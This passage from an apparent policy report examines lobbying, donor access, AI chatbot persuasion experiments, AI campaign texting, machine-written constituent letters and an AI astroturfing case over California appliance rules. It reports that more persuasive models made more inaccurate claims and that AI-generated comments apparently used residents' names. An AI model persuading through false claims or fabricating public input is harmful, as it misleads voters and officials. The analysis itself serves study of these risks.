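When a senator leaves office, a former aide who now lobbies loses a contact in power but keeps their knowledge of policy and procedure. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, used such departures to estimate the value of the contact. Using lobbying firms' six-monthly reports from 1998 to 2008, they compared lobbyists whose former bosses left with lobbyists whose former bosses, in the same party and chamber, stayed.

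Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that when a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost 24% of their contract revenue, or about $182,000 a year for the median former aide. Their revenue had not been falling beforehand. It dropped in the first six months after the senator left and was still about 20% lower three years later. The loss was 36% if the senator had served on the Finance Committee and 31% if the senator had served on Appropriations, but there was no clear loss if the senator had served on neither. Former aides to House members had a significant loss only if the member had served on the powerful Ways and Means Committee, in which case it was 35%.

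A lobbyist still knows tax law after a senator retires, so clients must have been paying for something else as well. Part of that may still have been information, since a former aide knows which arguments annoy the senator and which home-state employer the senator worries about. This knowledge becomes worthless when the access does, and an AI system could use it only if somebody had recorded it. The remaining three-quarters of the revenue also pays for the lobbyist's other contacts, so it doesn't measure how much AI could replace. The Senate estimate is based on only 88 lobbyists who lost a senator.

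Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think their results count against theories in which lobbyists mainly supply expertise, including the subsidy theory. Hall and Deardorff could reply that a lobbyist who loses an ally on the Finance Committee has lost an unusually productive person to subsidize. But a lobbyist whose main asset was expertise should have found another ally within three years, and most of the drop in revenue remained after that time.

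Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, asked whether lobbyists stick to issues or to politicians. They identified about 37,000 people who lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2008. No public record shows who knows whom, so they counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had personally donated to his or her campaign. This measure misses many real ties, since only 39% of lobbyists with a relative in Congress had donated to that relative.

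Bertrand and colleagues found that when politicians moved to new committees, connected lobbyists tended to follow them. If a legislator moved from health to defense, for example, a lobbyist who had donated to that legislator was more likely to start working on defense. In comparisons that controlled for stable differences between lobbyists and between politicians, connected pairs took up 17% to 35% more new issues in common than the average pair. The pattern held only when the lobbyist and politician were in the same party.

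They also estimated how connections and expertise affect what clients pay. The average lobbying report covered $63,200 of work. A lobbyist connected to a politician who handled the issue raised the price by 8% to 10%, and a specialist in the issue raised it by 3% to 5%. Specialists did not earn more when Congress became busy with their issue, because other lobbyists started working on it. So issue expertise was fairly easy to replace even before AI.

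A model that made every lobbyist a specialist would therefore remove a premium of only about $1,900 to $3,200 from the average report. The premium understates the value of information because lobbyists who weren't specialists also provided some. Price also reflects scarcity as well as usefulness. A campaign needs correct legal text as much as it needs an introduction to the committee chair, but it pays more for the introduction if fewer people can provide it.

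Expertise did matter to some politicians. About 17% of the nonspecialists connected to a typical politician belonged to the other party, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among specialists. This suggests that politicians are more willing to hear from the other side when the person knows the subject. But specialists from the other party made up only 7.6% of a politician's connected lobbyists, compared with 59.1% for nonspecialists from the same party. An AI system could often do the job of those other-party specialists by giving an aide the best case against the testing bill.

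### Who gets the meeting

High fees show that clients believe connections help. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested part of that belief in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action emailed 191 House offices, all of the same party, asking each to meet about a dozen of the group's local members to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. All the members had donated to political campaigns. CREDO Action told 64 randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors, and told the other 127 only that they were constituents. It did not tell any office that the visitors had donated to that particular legislator.

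Eight of the 64 offices that heard about the donations (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff. Three of the other 127 (2.4%) did the same. When meetings with other senior staff are included, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. The shares offering any meeting at all were similar, at 48% and 43%, and the gap could easily be chance.

The visitors, the bill and the request were the same in both groups, so better information can't explain the gap. A model could have written a more persuasive email, but a few words about donations affected whether a senior person would attend the meeting. Mentioning donations may also have suggested that the visitors cared more about the bill, or that their group was better organized.

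The experiment provides much less evidence on whether a meeting changes policy. Only nine of the legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, and several of them had never answered the emails. The proportion who cosponsored was the same in both groups. With so few cosponsors, Kalla and Broockman could not tell whether access affected support for the bill. The results also come from one liberal group's requests to one party, and only 11 offices offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff.

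### When information is enough

The best evidence that information can change policy by itself comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, gave more weight to larger studies and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. In another experiment, the researchers told mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. According to Columbia Business School, the mayors attended a presentation at the annual convention of the National Confederation of Municipalities and took home a printed policy brief.

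Between 15 and 24 months later, the information had raised the chance that a municipality was sending the letters by 10 percentage points, or about a third, which implies a rise from roughly 30% to 40%. That is a large effect for one talk and a leaflet, and AI could write the leaflet for almost nothing.

A law on outside testing is a much harder case. A mayor can order reminder letters without a coalition, and the letters cost little and face little organized opposition. The testing bill needs a majority in both chambers of Congress, and developers may have good reasons to fight it. Information is more likely to be enough when the official can act alone, as when an agency employee chooses between two test procedures that nobody has lobbied about. A campaign with a lot of AI analysis and few contacts might do better to send the analysis to that employee than to Congress.

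The mayors also heard the research from people at their own association's convention, and somebody had to choose the finding and get the mayors to attend. The experiment doesn't show whether an emailed summary from an unknown sender would have worked as well. A chatbot might suggest reminder letters to a mayor who asked how to collect more tax, but a mayor who had never considered them might not ask.

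Results from American legislatures are less encouraging. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' policy positions. These were real lobbyists, so having a person deliver the information was not enough either. The result fits the subsidy theory, in which lobbyists help their allies do more rather than change anyone's mind. But the finding is about positions, not effort, so it doesn't show that the help was useless to legislators who already agreed.

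Overall, the evidence suggests that relationships matter more for who gets heard in Congress, and that information matters more for some decisions an official can make alone. The evidence is weakest on whether either one changes a contested law, which is the question a funder cares about most.

### Chatbots and the flood of memos

These studies may overstate the future value of connections, because aides can now ask a chatbot about a technical bill instead of calling a lobbyist. In a 2006 statement quoted by Bertrand and colleagues, the Republican leader John Boehner called many lobbyists "complete mysteries to us" and said that members can tell which lobbyists are honest only through long-standing relationships. If relationships mainly show members whose information is reliable, a tool that checks the information directly could make those relationships much less valuable.

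AI also gives aides more to check. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), a summary of the Brazilian research, already warned that local officials could face too much information as interested parties sent them selective evidence. A competent memo used to take an organization several days of skilled work, so an aide could infer that the sender was at least serious, but now anyone can use AI to write one.

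Whether contacts gain or lose value depends on how well the aide's AI system detects misleading memos. Suppose 80% of well-written memos from strangers were reliable before AI, and only 40% are now. Memos from a trusted contact are reliable 95% of the time in both periods. The AI system rejects some misleading memos and never rejects a reliable one. The table shows the share of the remaining memos that are reliable.

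| Situation | Strangers' memos | Contact's memos | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 95% | 15 |
| After AI, no checking | 40% | 95% | 55 |
| After AI, system catches 75% of misleading memos | 73% | 99% | 26 |
| After AI, system catches 95% of misleading memos | 93% | nearly 100% | 7 |

With these invented numbers, the contact is worth more than before AI if the system catches fewer than about 88% of the misleading memos, and less if it catches more. So the two predictions about trusted contacts could both be right, because contacts could become more valuable for a few years while AI produces memos faster than it can check them, and less valuable after that.

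The system will also check some types of claims better than others. It can check a quotation from a statute and may notice that a memo leaves out an important study, but it can't check private facts such as a developer's real testing costs. Aides will probably need contacts less for public facts, but just as much for private ones.

An aide working on the testing bill has another reason to want a human contact, which is that some of the leading chatbots come from companies the bill would regulate. Hall and Deardorff point out that legislators can usually tell what a lobbyist wants from the group's testimony and press releases, and that a lobbyist caught lying may lose access. The aide knows what OpenAI and Anthropic lobby for, but can't easily tell whether those interests affect a chatbot's answer about testing. It would help to compare several models, including one from a developer the bill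 wouldn't cover, and to call an expert who doesn't work for any of the companies.

AI companies' spending on lobbying kept growing in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. But the totals don't separate payments for contacts from payments for analysis.

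A better test will begin in January 2027, when the senators who retired or lost in the November elections leave office. Researchers could repeat Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' comparison for lobbyists who used to work for those senators. If chatbots have made contacts less valuable, these lobbyists' revenue should fall by less than 24%. If congressional aides now rely on people they know to sort through the memos, it should fall by more. One election will probably affect too few lobbyists to settle the question, so a clear answer may take until 2031 or later.

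## Whether AI can persuade and mobilize the public

A campaign that can't get a legislator's senior aide to call back can try to reach the legislator through voters. The testing campaign might text people in the committee chair's district, talk with those who reply, and ask anyone who agrees with it to call the chair's office or come to a public meeting. AI can now hold these conversations, which used to require volunteers or paid canvassers, and in experiments it changes more minds than skilled people do. But the campaign also needs people to make the calls and attend the meetings, and it needs legislators to keep taking calls and attendance seriously after AI has made some of them almost free to generate.

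### Persuasion experiments

The two best-known studies were published in December 2025, one in Nature and one in Science. In the Nature study, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate in a real election and measured how far people's preferences moved. About 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of earlier presidential ads. Published accounts differ on how far the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters, giving either 1.51 or 2.3 points. In Canada and Poland, where 3,648 people took part before the 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

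*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect was again 10 points or more when the researchers tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Most Americans already had firm views about Trump and Harris, but far fewer had thought much about psychedelics. Public opinion on outside testing of AI models is probably more like opinion on the ballot measure.

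In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, shifted opinions by about 12 percentage points compared with a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

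The models persuaded people mainly by making factual claims, some of them inaccurate. Telling a model to use information and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But the more persuasive models were also less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

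The false claims were probably a side effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author on both studies, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. The testing campaign could check its chatbot's claims and remove the false ones. The chatbot would be somewhat less persuasive, because it would have less to say, but it would also be much less likely to embarrass the legislators who support the bill.

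Neither study compared chatbots with skilled people arguing in the same format. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, top performers from an online persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win a £1,000 prize. AI shifted opinions by about 13 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for the canvassers. After 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours studying what the AI would have said in their place, they shifted opinions by 9.7 points.

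The AI's advantage came mostly from producing more text in less time. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Campaign texts also have to be short. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots from Convos, a company that sells AI texting to campaigns, which introduce themselves in a sentence and then ask a question. At that length, a bot probably loses most of its advantage over a very good volunteer. But a campaign can run a thousand copies of the bot, far more than the number of volunteers it could ever find who argue like debating champions.

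Opponents of the testing bill can use the same tools. In the Science study, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one after the researchers added a second model to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies. In most of these experiments, people heard only one side. In a real campaign over the bill, voters might hear from both sides' chatbots, and the effects could partly cancel each other out.

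The effects of persuasion fade even when no one argues the other side. Participants in the study of debaters were surveyed again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A donor therefore gains little from mass persuasion in 2027 if Congress votes in 2028. Of the campaign's tasks that involve the public, mass persuasion is the easiest to postpone until a vote is near and then buy as AI labor.

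### Getting people to reply

Unlike the researchers, who paid people to talk to a chatbot, a campaign has to get strangers to answer a text. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent more than 3 million messages during the 2026 campaigns and had over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour.

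In the Nature study, about one American in 25 changed how they intended to vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). If Parsi's conversations had worked as well, his 23,000 texts would have won over about 16 people. Only a third of the study's effect lasted a month, which would leave about five. Rand also cautions that intentions are different from votes.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured the cost of getting people's attention. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk with a chatbot and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents to run the model, so free AI labor would have lowered the cost by little more than 1%.

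Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot cost $74 per persuaded voter, if those conversations were as persuasive as the ones in their survey experiments. Paying people to talk to the chatbot would reduce the cost to between $48 and $53, compared with $100 for video ads. The figure for ads depends on how much of an ad's effect in a survey would survive in real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to guess this share and used the lowest answer, 1%, but applied no such discount to the chatbot. With the experts' median answer of 14%, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

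Telling people that they are talking to a machine may not weaken the argument much. Chen and colleagues found no difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that claimed to be human and one that identified itself as AI. According to Javaid, California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that they are using a virtual assistant. Such rules could still reduce replies, and low reply rates are already the main weakness of AI texting. Developers could limit political persuasion by having their models refuse to do it, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the chatbots in its experiment argued the assigned side in every conversation.

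### Texts and doorsteps

Human canvassers also find it hard to change votes. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, including nine new ones with a national door-to-door operation. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people choose in a general election is zero. Contact many months before the election often persuaded people, but the effect disappeared by the time they voted. Campaigns did change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where people can't simply follow their party.

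Canvassers are better at getting people to vote at all. In an experiment at six sites, they reached only 14% to 45% of the households on their lists. But they raised turnout by 7.1 percentage points among the people they reached, and by 2.1 points across everyone they tried to reach, according to J-PAL, a research center that runs and summarizes randomized trials. Ordinary text messages raised turnout by 0.25 points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*.

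The canvassers had an easier job because they worked in local elections, when voters hear from fewer campaigns. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, which re-analyzes 240 experiments, found that the effects of mobilization were 33% to 76% smaller in midterm and presidential elections. With a reduction of that size, the canvassers' effect would be 0.5 to 1.4 points, still two to six times that of a text.

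AI can improve on an ordinary text mainly by talking with the people who reply. Even if every one of Parsi's 400 conversations had produced a vote that wouldn't otherwise have happened, turnout among the 23,000 recipients would have risen by only 1.7 points, less than the 2.1 points the canvassers added in local elections. But a text costs far less than a visit, so a campaign with little money might get more votes per dollar by texting.

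### From agreement to action

The testing campaign can make progress without changing anyone's mind if enough people who already agree contact the committee chair. AI looks more promising for mobilizing supporters than for changing minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) used eight real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. Those who had talked with AI about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

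The methods that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most petition signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, the least of eight strategies. A model that could combine strategies, such as helping people plan when to act or asking for a small commitment first, raised the rate by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

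This may help explain why Vector trains its texting agents in deep canvassing, a method built on long, sympathetic listening. In the Science study, a prompt based on deep canvassing changed opinions less than a simple instruction to be persuasive, but the method might still be good at getting supporters to act.

Signing an online petition takes little effort. When the researchers asked participants to click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the group behind the petition, the AI conversations added only 2.3 clicks on average. That effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded a petition about child poverty.

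AI did much better at raising donations. In the final experiment of the study with debaters and canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. But the participants were giving away money they had only just received. About four and a half months later, neither the AI conversations nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Participants in these experiments also didn't have to do anything as demanding as phoning a legislator or attending a public meeting.

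Parsi's campaign uses AI for the first contact with voters and plans to have human phone bankers follow up. The campaign receives a transcript of each AI conversation and a score for how closely the voter agrees with Parsi, who has also called many of the voters who disagreed. The testing campaign could work the same way, with AI sorting 23,000 strangers and an organizer calling the few hundred who engaged. Cheap AI would then give the organizer more useful calls to make, as supporters of the complement view expect.

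### When letters cost nothing to write

Suppose the organizer succeeds and supporters start writing to the chair. A letter has traditionally shown how much someone cares, because an indifferent person would not make the effort to write one. If AI removes that effort, the chair can learn much less from a letter about how much its sender cares.

An invented example shows how large the loss could be. A district has 10,000 constituents, and 10% of them care deeply about testing AI models. If writing a letter takes an hour, 20% of those people and 0.5% of everyone else write one. If AI makes it effortless, 50% of those who care deeply and 20% of everyone else do.

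| Letters to the office (invented numbers) | Writing takes an hour | AI makes it effortless |
|---|---|---|
| From the 1,000 who care deeply | 200 | 500 |
| From the other 9,000 | 45 | 1,800 |
| Total | 245 | 2,300 |
| Share from people who care deeply | 82% | 22% |

Constituents who cared deeply used to be 40 times as likely to write as others, and now they are only 2.5 times as likely. An office that interprets each letter as it did before will greatly overestimate how strongly people in the district feel. It may notice the sudden increase and stop trusting the total, but it can't tell which 500 letters came from constituents who care deeply.

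Some of the change is welcome. The 300 additional people who care deeply may include someone with two jobs, or someone who finds it hard to write formal English, and AI has given them a way to contact their representative. However, the representative's office now has a reason to pay less attention to the messages it receives.

A campaign gains nothing by being the only one not to use AI. If the two sides have equal support and only the opponents use AI, the chair gets 245 letters for the bill and 2,300 against it. If both sides use AI, the chair's office may ignore letters from both, and people who would have written without AI lose their influence too.

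Political texting has followed a similar course. Americans received about 15 billion political texts in 2022, or 50 for every phone, according to an estimate in Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control* (2024). Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that texting worked until campaigns overused it. Alter thinks AI would do more good by finding new ways to reach people than by trying to fix texting, which they already hate.

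### Machine-written letters and borrowed names

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would treat machine-written emails as real. They sent 32,000 emails on six issues to more than 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails, and the early language model GPT-3 wrote the rest. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that the legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the machine-written ones.

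Kreps and Kriner measured credibility by replies because they expected a busy legislator to ignore an obviously robotic message. On gun control and health policy, AI-written and human-written messages had virtually identical reply rates, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. On education, the AI-written messages had a slightly higher rate, though the difference could be due to chance.

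Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so legislators' offices probably can no longer identify AI-written letters by the quality of the writing. But they may be warier now, since many of their own staff use chatbots. The experiment also measured only whether legislators replied, not whether the letters affected their votes.

Astroturfing makes an organized campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary citizens. Unlike the letters in the invented district, its messages don't have to come from people who live there. In one case, in June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments generated by CiviClick, a company with an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles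 Times investigation carried by Government Technology. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the company and that the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

The agency's staff contacted a sample of the supposed authors, and at least three said they had not written, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). Their answers suggest that some of the comments were false, but three denials are too few to estimate how many. Planning Magazine says the emails swayed the board's decision. They may have, since two members switching their votes would have reversed the result, but the members may have had other reasons to vote no.

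Officials have mostly responded after the event. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). A few days earlier, environmental groups had alleged that another campaign, aimed at air regulators, used residents' names without their consent. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation Into AI Campaign That Used Residents' Identities* (2026) describes this as part of a growing pattern. Prosecution might deter people from stealing names, but it would not stop a company from helping 20,000 real but barely interested people send a comment with one click.

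### Identity checks, phone calls and visits

Verifying each writer's identity has the same limit. Everyone who writes in the invented district is a real constituent, so a perfect identity check would leave the share of committed writers at 22%. If a sponsor had added 2,700 forged letters, that share would have fallen to 10%, and the check would have restored it to 22%. The effort of completing the check might deter a few indifferent people, but the check might also deter people who lack the right documents or don't want an official record of their opinions.

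An office could learn more by phoning a random sample of the writers. If staff called 50 of the 2,300 and judged from each conversation how much the person cared, they would expect to find about 11 who cared deeply, and could conclude that the true share was probably between 10% and 34%. That range is wide, but it rules out the old figure of 82%, and the chair would learn that at least a couple of hundred committed voters had written. The calls might take one employee a day or two. They would work only if people answered the phone and staff could tell real concern from politeness, which they could start to do by asking what the letter said.

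Going to a public meeting still takes an evening, however good AI becomes. Suppose that 5% of the voters who care deeply would attend, and 0.05% of everyone else. The audience would be about 50 voters who care deeply and four or five others, so the first group would make up about 92% of it. AI can help raise attendance by finding sympathetic people, sending reminders and answering questions in any language, but each person still has to go in person. For the testing campaign, those 50 people might well be worth more than 2,300 letters.

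Attendance is also an imperfect measure of how much people care. Parents of small children, people who work evenings and those who live far away may care just as much but stay home, and a sponsor can pay people to turn up. Private meetings are even scarcer, so offices have to choose whom to see, and the CREDO Action experiment suggests they favor political donors. If offices stop trusting letters and rely more on visits, donors could gain a larger advantage over everyone else.

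## Who has the standing to speak: accountability, representation and lived experience

If legislators' offices come to distrust letters, campaigns will depend more on people who appear in person, most formally by testifying at a committee hearing. Suppose the committee considering the testing bill invites a mother whose 15-year-old son spent months talking with a chatbot. The boy came to believe that his family was poisoning him, the chatbot agreed, and he spent five weeks in a hospital. His mother tells the committee that the developer had tested the model and found nothing wrong, and she asks for outside testers. An AI system could have written the same statement and read it aloud in a synthetic voice.

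Who reads a statement at a hearing may matter for four reasons beyond the information it contains. When a mother testifies, the committee can hold her responsible for what she says, and other parents may have authorized her to speak for them. She lived through what she describes, and she takes a risk by describing it in public. An AI system lacks some of these things by definition, so no new law or better model could supply them, and it lacks others only because of current law or custom.

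### What the mother has that an AI system lacks

Taking responsibility for a statement requires more than signing it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which has three conditions: others must be able to observe what someone does, a competent body must be able to make them justify it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. An AI system could meet the first two conditions well, since its operator can keep a full record of its work and it can answer questions for as long as a committee wants. The third is harder to meet because a committee can't fine a system that owns nothing.

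People can sue companies even though companies, like AI, can't go to jail. Fines work on companies because their owners don't want to lose money, and Congress could make the operator of an AI witness liable in the same way. Current law is therefore the main obstacle to this kind of responsibility for AI, except for people who hold the view behind Susskind's moral limits, that only a human can bear it. In the meantime, a person or organization can sign what the AI wrote, though a careful signer has to spend time checking it.

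A spokesperson's authorization comes from the group, so an AI system could have it too. If 400 families with similar experiences elect the mother as their spokesperson, she can say "we" to the committee. The same families could vote to let an AI system speak for them. At a hearing, the barrier is mostly custom, because committees invite people. For some roles the barrier is law, such as the Constitution's age and citizenship requirements for members of Congress.

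The families would also have to decide what kind of representative they wanted. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies an old distinction to AI. A delegate does what constituents would do, while a trustee follows their own judgment about what is best. AI already has some of a delegate's skills. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), researchers trained six language models on policy preferences that people recorded during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted individual preferences better than a rule that assumed everyone supports all of their party's policies.

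But predicting people's views is different from having their permission to speak for them. If a model guessed the 400 families' views on a clause with 90% accuracy, it would misstate the views of 40 families, and the other 360 still wouldn't have given it permission. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a system in which AI representatives deliberate for their users, who can inspect and correct them. That is closer to permission, if users actually make corrections. If the committee's chair suddenly offered a compromise, an AI delegate might even do better than the mother, because it could text all 400 families and report their answers within hours.

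Experience is the one thing AI lacks by definition, because no AI system was the boy's mother. Whether AI systems have any experiences is an open question, but they don't have hers. The committee may learn more about what the model did from the chatbot operator's complete record of the conversations than from her, but that record can't show what happened at home. Most human advocates, including the campaign's director, also lack such experience, though human commenters in the DOCKET data drew on experience far more often than GPT-5-mini did.

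The mother risks having her son's classmates learn about his illness, strangers abuse her online, and the developer's lawyers search her past for anything that discredits her. Her willingness to testify anyway is evidence of how much she cares, as is the effort of writing a letter without AI. An AI system loses nothing by testifying. Its operator could post a $100,000 bond and forfeit the money if a court found the statement false, but that would show the operator's confidence, not the system's. AI will have nothing of its own to risk at least as long as the law doesn't let it own anything, and perhaps longer if there is nothing it minds losing. Taking a risk also shows only that a witness is sincere, and the mother may still be wrong about whether the chatbot caused her son's illness.

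### What the law requires of lobbyists and witnesses

Federal law deals mainly with responsibility. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual whose paid work for a client includes more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Above a certain level of income or spending, the lobbyist's firm or employer must register with Congress within 45 days. It must then report every quarter which issues it worked on, who lobbied and roughly how much money was involved. Twice a year, each lobbyist must report political contributions and certify that they know and have followed Congress's rules on gifts. Knowing violations can bring fines of up to $200,000, and corrupt ones up to five years in prison.

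The definition depends on how much time an individual spends lobbying, so AI may create a gap in the law. Suppose the testing campaign's AI system emailed 500 congressional aides a month while no employee spent more than 5% of their time on lobbying. On a literal reading, the campaign would employ no lobbyists and might not have to register, even though it would contact more offices than many lobbying firms do. Congress could close the gap by counting contacts or spending instead of people's hours.

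The Act doesn't count testimony at a hearing as a lobbying contact, so the mother wouldn't have to register. She would normally have to submit a written statement in advance, and House rules would require her to disclose certain government grants and foreign payments. Members can put a witness under oath, though they often don't at hearings on legislation. A sworn witness who willfully states something important that they don't believe commits perjury and can go to prison for up to five years. Lying to a committee can be a crime even without an oath. A subpoenaed witness who refuses to answer relevant questions risks prosecution for contempt of Congress.

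Perjury depends on what the witness believes, so an honest mistake doesn't count. To apply the law to an AI witness, a court would have to decide whether the system believed its statement and then whom to punish. The mother could still have AI draft her testimony, and the campaign could submit an AI-written statement for the record in its own name, but the mother would have to answer questions about her son herself.

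### Caputo's lessons from administrative law

The law identifies who must answer for a statement, but it gives little guidance on which work people should keep doing themselves. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, the rules that control government agencies. An agency usually knows more about its subject than the legislators who created it and the judges who review it, and it may drift from its original purpose. People who hand work to a very capable AI system face both problems.

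When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it must be extremely explicit when it delegates a "major question". Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. People should delegate specific tasks for specific purposes, and either make the most important decisions themselves or supervise them closely. Caputo's examples are thresholds for critical risks and rules for the military use of autonomous AI.

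Judges often can't tell whether an agency's technical decision was right, so they check how the agency reached it. The agency must have considered all the evidence and give its true reasons, not plausible ones it thought of afterward. Caputo would require the same of AI systems. Techniques for studying a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning might eventually offer a better guarantee than courts get from human officials, but only if the reasons a model writes down are the ones that determine its decisions.

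Agencies must also let the public comment on proposed rules. Caputo gives two reasons for keeping this requirement when AI does the work. People affected by a decision often know things the decision-maker doesn't, and their participation makes the decision more legitimate. An AI system could collect the mother's knowledge by interviewing her, but her participation can't make a decision more legitimate if nobody asked her.

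Within these limits, Caputo sees a lot of room for delegation. For example, AI could work out a threshold for when a developer should run a full set of risk evaluations, and an accountable person could accept or reject it. AI could also decide how to divide a limited team of testers among possible dangers, as long as it explained its choices and a person approved any very large change.

The testing campaign could apply the same rules to its own work. Its director might ask an AI system for the highest threshold that would still cover every model capable of helping with a biological attack, and require it to list its evidence and reasons. Whether to give up publishing test results to win the chair's vote would be a major question, which the coalition's members should decide themselves.

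Caputo calls the analysis preliminary. It fits government better than advocacy, because an agency's rules bind people who disagree with them, while a committee can ignore an advocate's bad memo. An advocate can therefore reasonably delegate more to AI than a regulator can, except when speaking for other people, who have to live with whatever the advocate concedes.

### Whether people accept AI in political decisions

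In surveys, people tend to accept AI that helps human decision-makers. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) reports an online experiment in which 572 people evaluated decisions by EU politicians, by AI systems, or by both together. They considered the current arrangement, in which politicians decide without AI, the most democratic, but they rated the decision-making process and its results about the same whether politicians worked alone or with AI. An experiment of this size could have missed a small difference. *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* (Raviv, 2025) reports experiments within a national US survey in which people were more likely to accept algorithms that assist human decision-makers than algorithms that replace them.

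People may avoid a process because AI is running it. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a public discussion of policy if AI would run it than if humans would, and that they expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. This "AI penalty" was largest among people skeptical of AI's role in society, and small or absent among those who saw its benefits.

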